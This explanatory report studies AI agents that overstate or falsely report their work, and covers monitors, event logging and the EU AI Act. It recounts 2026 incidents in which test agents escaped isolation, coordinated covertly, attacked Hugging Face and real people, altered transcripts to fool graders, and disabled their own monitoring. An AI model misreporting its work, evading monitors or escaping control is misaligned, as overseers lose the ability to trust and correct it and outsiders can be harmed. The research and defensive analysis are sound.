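| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
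| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request needs permission only for its first account |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning from a software backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while it fails |

The largest set of files would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, so those models had room to read everything. The prompts applied no pressure and asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. Each commercial model worked in its own company's tool, such as Claude Code or Codex, and four open models worked in Claude Code. Each model ran each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

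A program measured how much the agents had read. It counted a file as opened if any tool result contained a line found in no other file, and it included everything that subagents read. This standard was lenient enough that one GPT-5.6 Sol run's claim to have read all 240 proofs counted as accurate, although the run had read only 57% of their lines.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the runs in which the agent had not opened some files. It read each run's final message, saved report and list of opened and unopened files, and classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed a complete review.

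Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted this in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. These two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: complete review claimed |
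|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

A claim of a complete review was therefore weak evidence that the agent had opened every file. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, 409 of the 775 claims would be false, so a claim would raise the chance that the agent had opened everything from 32% to at most 47%.

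Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim because it usually did not say how much it had covered. A monitor that checked only whether each statement was true would clear most of its misleading reports. In the release check, GPT-5.6 Terra made a true but misleading statement. It wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents.

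Agents can also say precisely what they did not check. In one review of the proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, broke that number down by folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

### What the false claims concealed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Unread text accounts for much of the difference, and the false claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not.

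Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects, 77%, partly because many of those runs involved the proofs, whose errors were hard to spot. But their users knew that somebody still had to check the work. Across all the runs, agents missed 1,702 defects, and only 367 of those misses (22%) came with a warning that the review was incomplete.

Opening a file doesn't guarantee that the agent checks it, either. When the researchers gave a model only one flawed proof, it approved the proof in some runs. In its reports, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form without noting the change, and claimed that every step had a justification, though the flawed step was the only one that had none. A log of opened files would support these reports, because the model did open the file.

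When Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report had made a false claim or merely left out the gap, which doesn't affect the 80% figure. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, since a judge can repeat the same mistake eight times.

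The tasks are a bigger limitation on the results than the judge is. There were only five, and the researchers made them demanding because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. The 68% and 80% figures therefore apply to long, tedious reviews rather than to agents' work in general.

Agents correct some false reports. *Truthgate* (2026) checked coding agents against a record that the agents could not edit. In 5 of 40 runs, the agent's first command wrote both the program and a report claiming that the tests passed, before any test had run. When the tests failed, all five agents rewrote their reports honestly. None of the 40 final reports contained a false claim, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The results may differ so much because a failed test directly contradicts the report, whereas an agent that skips 59 files gets no error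 message. Anyone who acted on one of the five early reports before it was corrected would still have relied on tests that had not been run.

### False claims in real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not estimate how many claims in real reports were false, because their AI judge was too unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people annotate sessions from the same collection, SWE-chat. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work that preceded them, and another verified the annotations. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

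By this standard, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The researchers could not settle some claims from the surviving records but kept the reports containing them in the total, so the true share may be higher.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had conceded the point. They classified 339 claims, some of them in more than one category:

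- Overstated success (69%), such as announcing that a task is complete when part of it is missing.
- Misreported observations (13%), such as a wrong count or a test result that the output doesn't show.
- Faulty technical explanations (12%), such as presenting a guess about the cause of a bug as established.
- Misattributed evidence (8%), such as crediting an edit to the wrong page of an application.

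These shares cover only errors that somebody noticed. An agent's false explanation of a bug may be harder for a user to catch than a feature that doesn't work, so false explanations could make up a larger share of the errors that nobody noticed.

User complaints have the same limitation. *Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 Reddit posts, in which an AI classifier found 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 10.3% of these descriptions, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, though the agent had reported updating that file.

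That percentage is weak evidence of how often agents misreport. In the same study's survey of 73 experienced users, the number who had experienced a kind of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so complaints probably underrepresent them.

### From a real action to a broader outcome

Many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues studied began with work the agent had actually done. In one session, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool. It tested the plugin with a mock client instead of the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

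The test showed that the plugin could start with a stand-in for OpenCode's services. The agent gave an assurance that it would start with the actual services, which the test had not used. In other sessions, the agent also went from something it did to claiming a broader outcome.

| What the agent did | What it reported | What it had not established |
|---|---|---|
| Merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch | "Done" | That the requested pull request used that branch; it tracked one in another repository |
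| Pushed a fix and saw a healthy service | Production was "deployed and healthy" | That the healthy service was running the fix; it was running an older version |
| Ran a code checker and kept only the summary line | "All clean" | That the checker had found no errors; the line showed only that it had run |
| Raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 results | A refresh would show all the serious findings | That the page used the default; it still requested 100 |

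Everything in the left column happened, so a reviewer who checks whether the agent ran the tests or pushed the branch will find that it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggested marking unverified claims automatically. This would catch an invented test, but a simple version would probably leave the plugin report unmarked, because the log does contain a relevant test that passed. To catch that report, the checker has to compare the conditions of the test with those in the claim.

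Such a mistake also takes time to resolve once a user notices it. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving it took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. A false count may need only a correction, but the agent that had written "Done" still had to deliver the changes to the right repository.

### Obstacles that newer models leave out

An agent can create the same false impression by not mentioning what kept it from finishing the task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of four quarterly reports, and one file is missing. If the agent summarizes the other three without mentioning the missing one, it implies that the summary covers the whole year.

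OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as the older model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone can't show that a model meant to deceive.

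Newer models therefore don't necessarily write more honest reports. Smyth and colleagues also found that when a review was incomplete, the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to mislead as the less capable ones.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. But a company that runs the same models in its own software would have to write and test such instructions itself.

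### Instructions, self-audits and activity logs

Two experiments on open models measured how well such interventions work. The table shows the percentage of reports that were false. The two groups of rows come from different tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.

| Intervention | Agents | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to report failures honestly | Gemma 3 12B | 58% | 38% |
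| Instruction to report failures honestly | Qwen3-8B | 74% | 33% |
| Self-audit when a warning signal appears | Gemma 3 12B | 58% | 19% |
| Self-audit when a warning signal appears | Qwen3-8B | 74% | 16% |
| True log of the agent's actions | Agents that asked permission only after acting | 80% | 71% |
| Disclosure rule | Muse Glimmer 30B | 80% | 31% |
| Disclosure rule | Qwen3.8 27B | 58% | 47% |
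| Disclosure rule | gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 42% |

The first four rows come from Xu, Song and colleagues, who tested agents on tasks they could not complete as instructed because a file was unreadable or a download failed. They counted a report as false if it implied success anyway. A plain request for honesty cut false reports by a third in one model and by more than half in the other.

The self-audit worked better. A small classifier reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and estimates the risk of a false report at each step. If the risk is high, the agent must stop and check whether the evidence supports its progress. It may have to check again before sending the final report. In a separate comparison on Gemma, the rate of false reports was 17% with both checks, 31% without the mid-task check and 36% without the final one. Combining the audit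 with the honesty instruction lowered the rates to 14% for Gemma and 10% for Qwen.

This method requires access to a model's activations, which most customers of commercial models don't have. The researchers compared it with different prompts but not with applying the same audit to every run, so routine checking might achieve some of the improvement.

The other rows come from Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*. In their simulated office tasks, agents sometimes took unauthorized actions and then misreported them. Showing the agent a true log of its actions barely helped. The agents already had those facts in their context, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the false reports. A log is probably more useful to someone else checking the report.

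The disclosure rule, called an evidence contract, greatly reduced false reports by Muse but more than doubled those by gpt-oss. In one run, gpt-oss used a colleague's personal access token, which the policy prohibited. It omitted this when given a neutral request for a report, but under the disclosure rule it falsely stated that no step had violated the policy.

A possible explanation from Fayyazi and colleagues is that a model fills in the required statement with reassurance when its internal state doesn't reflect a violation. They measured how clearly each model's internal state reflected whether the action was allowed. The rule helped most in Muse, which had the clearest signal, and did harm in gpt-oss, which had almost none. Even for Muse, the benefit depended on the situation. In another set of runs, where the false reports took different forms, the rule did not significantly reduce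 them.

A company should therefore test a disclosure rule on the model it uses before relying on the rule. Even a rule that backfires gives a monitor with access to the raw record one advantage, because a statement that no step broke the policy is easier to check than silence.

### Reducing the failures themselves

Interventions at the reporting stage change only one part of the problem. As Fayyazi and colleagues point out, the chance of a misreported failure is a product:

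P(failure and false report) = P(failure) × P(false report | failure)

The researchers' most reliable way to prevent false reports was to prevent the unauthorized actions. Their system screened each action before it ran and, after repeated warnings, asked an approver. Across three model families, this cut the share of runs with a misreported violation from 9.6% to 1.1%.

Smyth and colleagues also required six models to delegate part of the review to subagents in 600 runs and prohibited delegation in another 600. With delegation, the share of reviews that were incomplete fell from 57% to 32.5%, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%. The researchers stress that delegation did not make the agents more honest. Multiplying the two shares, as before, shows that misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

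Some of the remaining false claims may have been honest mistakes by the orchestrator, which receives its subagents' reports but not a full record of what they read or skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Better instructions for the final report can't fix this if the orchestrator has no evidence that a subagent skipped a file.

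### Checking each claim against the run

A separate monitor can check an agent's report without relying on the agent's honesty, but it needs more than the report. Xu, Song and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to detect false reports by three small models. Given the task, the files and the final report, it scored an average AUC of 0.78. Adding the last 30% of the run raised this to 0.83, and providing the full run brought no further improvement. The end of a run probably contains most of the evidence about whether the agent finished the task, though an overseer who kept only the end would lose the record of earlier actions.

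Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with records of the run. Its instructions draw on the error categories from their study, so it looks for evidence that belongs to the wrong version or covers only part of a claim. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

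The test covered 2,356 claims, about 480 of which were unfaithful, judging by the published rates. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims and missed about 63, while the simple request found 60% and missed about 195. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, about 42 compared with 78. In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but users had to press a button to load more. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the simple request did not.

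In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's statement that installing a package had created a certain file, because the agent had never confirmed that the file existed. The installation normally creates that file. If a checker requires separate proof of every routine effect, developers may start to ignore its warnings.

The results cover only claims that people could settle from the records, so they don't show how well the checker handles other claims. This kind of checker also starts from what the report states, so it can refute a claim to have read every file but may miss skipped files that the agent never mentions.

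### Reports that carry their evidence

Agents could make checking easier by attaching the evidence for each important claim. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should identify the version it covers, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unverified. The agent would then have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client and that it had not yet checked startup in OpenCode. The user would have known what to try next and would not have mistaken the mock-client result for one from OpenCode.

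In the code checker example, showing the summary line beside "All clean" would have let the reader see that the line recorded that the run had finished, not that there were no errors. The researchers have not tested whether such reports help people make better decisions. But Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer found the most problems when it read a version of the run that linked points to evidence, which is a reason to expect some benefit.

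The format could also encourage agents to be too cautious. An agent that withdraws every uncertain claim avoids false statements but hides useful work. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing evaluators with three reports on the same run: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. An evaluator that penalizes only false claims would rate the accurate and overly cautious reports equally.

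Software can supply some of the evidence without asking the agent. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 reported that it had read the full source code, about 100 files, but it had opened only 41, and it missed all four planted defects. Smyth and colleagues measured this coverage with a program that needed only the files and the tool results. A review tool could print the number of files opened directly below the agent's claim, along with the names of the other 59.

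## Event logs and the agent incidents of 2026

As an agent works, other software records its actions in an event log, so a program can count the files the agent opened. The log has an entry for each action, usually with the time, the tool, the arguments (what the agent passed to the tool, such as a file name or a command) and a status such as "success" or "error".

If the log of the date-parser run had included tool-call arguments, it would have named the test file that the agent edited. It still wouldn't have included the line "1 skipped", because that line was in a tool result.

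### What a log entry leaves out

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The last column of this invented log lists facts that the entries don't contain.

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Status | Missing from the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read file | customers.csv | Success | The file has 40 duplicates |
| 10:02:40 | Run command | python cleanup.py | Success | The script deletes 4,000 records |
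| 10:02:55 | Run command | python sync.py | Success | The program runs for another hour and copies the file to an outside server |
| 10:03:20 | Send message | To the user, text redacted | Success | The agent reports that it removed 40 duplicates |

"Success" means only that the tool reported no error. For a program that keeps running in the background, it may mean only that the program started. The computer and the network keep their own logs, which might show the deletions and the transfer. But those logs usually identify a machine or an account, not an agent's run, so somebody has to match the entries to the run by time.

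Some companies record much more. A post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation recommends keeping a trace of every session that lists all model calls, tool calls and tasks handed to subagents, with times and costs. It also recommends an audit log to which software can only add entries. Since nobody can read hundreds of sessions a day, a program flags those with loops, high costs or tool errors, and people review the flagged ones. The agent in the example was quick and cheap and caused no errors, so the program probably wouldn't flag its session.

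The post also advises developers never to make an agent wait for the logging system. If that system is unreachable, the agent continues working and the entries may be lost. This keeps the service running, but a reviewer could mistake the gap for a period when the agent did nothing.

### Why companies redact logs

Claude Code can send an organization telemetry, or data about what the program is doing. As of June 2026, this telemetry redacts the model's responses by default. An organization that keeps this setting can't use the telemetry to find overclaiming, because the agent's claims are missing.

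Such a default makes sense because an agent's messages and tool results can contain passwords, customers' personal data and confidential code, and a log gathers them in one place. More people may then read them, since staff search the logs whenever something goes wrong. CNCF therefore calls removing personal data "non-negotiable" and advises developers to clean sensitive tool results before logging them. Privacy law also pushes companies in the EU to store no more personal data than they need.

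Agents may read logs too. In the attack on Hugging Face described below, agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. An agent with access to an unredacted log could find credentials there as well.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the service that supplied their software packages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work.

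OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble almost two months before the company connected its agents with the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's existence and significance |
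| June 27 | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A crashed package service, which agents had taken over with administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual requests from accounts tied to the package service | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the attack the next day |

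The responders already knew which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating, so a lack of logs doesn't explain the decision of June 27. They underestimated the significance of what they knew. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' full reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. If software had redacted every credential in those files, this clue would have been lost, but others would have remained, because the address of OpenAI's package service and the outside account also appeared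 in Hugging Face's investigation.

### What METR's investigators could read

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior, and they spent six days at the company. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes two main sources: about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

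The transcripts contained far more than an event log, but they lacked the time of each action, which even a basic log records. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls but said that recovering the rest wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the other times and checked their method against those 20 calls. Their account of how quickly the attack spread depends on these estimates.

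Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the run. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The copy of the board also didn't include some files and messages that agents exchanged elsewhere.

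What the investigators learned also depended on which transcripts they had. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. The investigators noted the limits of this set, and OpenAI later added every transcript from the period that matched a search for the message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others.

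### Transcripts that agents had altered

Many of the agents believed the scoring program would read their transcripts, and some worked on ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had altered. One transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL" and that had never run.

All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The AI models that searched for them missed some, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, so the true number is probably higher. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes. They found no agent that had erased earlier parts of its transcript, but a successful erasure might have left no trace.

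OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the investigators' transcripts. The graders and monitors may read a different copy, or OpenAI may consider a transcript intact if it correctly records what the tool returned, even when the agent had interfered with the tool. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, so they don't discuss the discrepancy. An event log built from the investigators' transcripts would have listed a command that never ran.

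The agents discussed these plans openly in their reasoning and showed little sign of trying to falsify it. The transcripts also showed the steps needed to prepare an alteration. Someone reading the whole transcript therefore had a much better chance of detecting the deception than someone reading only the altered results.

### AI analysts between the investigators and the record

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only parts of it. They were often reading summaries of the evidence, as Anthropic's reviewers do when they screen computer use.

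The investigators caught several errors. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported on an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the third analyst might have made the behavior sound too concerning, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

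GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed. Because of the errors they did catch, some anecdotes in their report are less certain than the basic sequence of events.

Readers of the published report see even less. OpenAI limited it to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

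The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The agreed period ended on July 13, but agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until July 19. OpenAI copied the message board the next day, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators think it's unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

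### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests and is adding sensors on the computers themselves to detect signs of trouble, such as an agent gaining extra privileges. It has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and tests of its leading models, and aims eventually to cover every model that can use tools. The company wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

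That last rule addresses the June 27 mistake more directly than the extra data does, because it requires responders to stop the test when they are unsure what an alert means. In June, the test continued.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it does not show how well the monitor would detect a new kind of incident, because OpenAI had already studied this one in detail. The company acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find such behavior in past runs.

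### AISI's agents and the real people they targeted

A few days after OpenAI contained its incident, agents that AISI was testing acted against people outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that targeted real people and organizations or otherwise went beyond the limits of the test.

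Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A project maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

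The behavior began on July 25, but AISI noticed it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alert prompted staff to look at the run, but they had to read the agent's activity to discover the malicious code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring specifically for actions outside the test's limits, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

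AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts. AISI doesn't say in its post whether those transcripts contained the model's full reasoning. Willison (2026) describes a figure in the accompanying technical report that labels the quoted reasoning "summarised". AISI may have shortened the reasoning for the figure, or may have received only summaries, as Anthropic's ordinary customers do.

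The transcripts were essential because the public record was misleading. On the software project's GitHub page, one account proposed the change and another vouched for it. A log of those events would be accurate, but only the transcript of the agent's run showed that both accounts belonged to the same agent. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, so anyone who read only the edited page would have seen a milder version of what happened.

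Reading one run at a time could also mislead reviewers. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. A reviewer who didn't know about the earlier run might not be able to tell where the accounts and files in the later runs came from. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem on a much larger scale, and had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them.

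### Did the agent know the people were real?

AISI could establish what the agents did but not what they believed. An agent that thinks it is attacking fictional people in a simulation has made a different mistake from one that knowingly attacks real people. In August, AISI described the evidence about the agents' beliefs as mixed.

Ordinary event logs omit a model's reasoning, which should be the best evidence of what it believed. But the follow-up study suggests that even full reasoning might not settle the question. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real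 people.

A monitor that accepted such reasoning could dismiss a real attack as a harmless exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that everything was simulated. Here, a plain list of actions could mislead a monitor less than a record that also includes the model's reasoning. Claude Code's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for the same reason.

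AISI responded to the incident by planning finer control over what its test agents can reach on the internet, and monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It also began checking past tests for similar behavior that nobody had noticed. By October, AISI (2026) had reported extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring. It has also released Transect, which it describes as a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

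### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

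An overseer could refute such a denial with a log entry that recorded the change to the monitoring settings, as long as the entry came from a system the agent couldn't switch off. If the agent had disabled the only log, the overseer would have just the denial and a gap in the log. Even an intact entry would show only that the settings changed. To judge whether the agent had misread its instructions, the overseer would also need the instructions and the agent's reasoning.

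### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires event logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles set out the main duties.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
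| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organizations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

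Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs but mostly leaves their contents open. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, and must help providers and deployers monitor it in use. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

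A provider of a high-risk agent could argue that a log of times, tools, arguments and statuses is enough. A regulator could reply that nobody can identify a dangerous situation without the tool results. The text supports either reading, depending on the system's purpose.

Even if the duties had been in force, they would probably not have covered either of the July incidents. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. AISI, a British government body, was testing models rather than using them for hiring or lending. But companies will run similar agents in high-risk settings, so it still matters how much a basic log would have helped the investigators.

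| What investigators wanted to know | Would a log of times, tools, arguments and statuses have helped? | What else they needed |
|---|---|---|
| When did each action happen? | Yes, and METR's transcripts lacked this | Nothing |
| How did agents work together? | Partly, if the arguments included the messages they sent | The messages they read, which arrive as tool results |
| Did the command in the record really run? | No | A record from outside the agent's environment |
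| What did a program do after it started? | No | Logs from the computer and the network |
| Did the agent think its targets were real? | No | Its reasoning, and tests of whether that reasoning is reliable |

Six months would have been long enough for most of this work, since agents first wrote a file to OpenAI's package service on April 20 and METR published its findings about four months later, on August 26. A search of older tests, like the one AISI has begun, could easily reach back more than six months.

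Article 12 also doesn't require the log to be kept where the system can't alter it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by outsiders, but in the Hugging Face incident, the agents under test altered the record themselves.

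## Training a model on what its overseer can see

Developers use records of agents' work to train agents as well as monitor them. If the records leave out certain failures, training can reward agents for failing in those ways.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers or runs and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the agent to get high scores from it. Suppose the raters see only the final reports of the agent that repaired the date parser. They will rate the run that skipped the leap-year test as highly as the run that handled leap years, because the two reports are identical. If honest attempts sometimes end in a report of failure but skipping the test never does, training will favor skipping the test.

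### Being good and looking good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches an agent when raters see only part of what happened. G is the true value of a run to the rater, and G_obs is the value the rater expects after seeing the view. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Averaging G over the runs a policy produces gives J, the policy's true value, and averaging G_obs gives J_obs, its apparent value. Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximize J_obs instead of J.

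The rater can err in two directions:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) is the overestimation error.

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs) is the underestimation error.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better than the best one and raters overestimate it more, on average.
- Overjustification means that the policy is worse than the best one and raters underestimate it less, on average. The agent has given up real value to make its good work visible.

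They prove that if the same events always produce the same view, and if no truly best policy is also the best-looking one, the policy that RLHF selects must show at least one of these failures. This follows because J_obs − J equals the average overestimation, E⁺, minus the average underestimation, E⁻. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater, so the agent need not intend to mislead anyone.

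### An agent that hides its error messages

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on such cards. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for getting CUDA to work. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points, or 6 if it suppresses the error messages. The rater reads only a log. If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA doesn't, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

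Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. An agent that logs its errors earns ½·11 + ½·(−4) = 3.5 on average, and the rater estimates its value correctly. An agent that hides them earns only ½·11 + ½·(−5) = 3.0. But the rater values a silent log at ½·(−5) + ½·1 = −2, and so estimates the second agent's average at ½·11 + ½·(−2) = 4.5. Training therefore selects the agent that hides errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

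Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater would then suspect it of hiding a failed CUDA installation. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because the logged errors show the rater that it hid nothing.

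| Situation | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, rater 50% suspicious | Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Same | Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| CUDA works 10% of the time, rater 90% suspicious | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Same | Tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |

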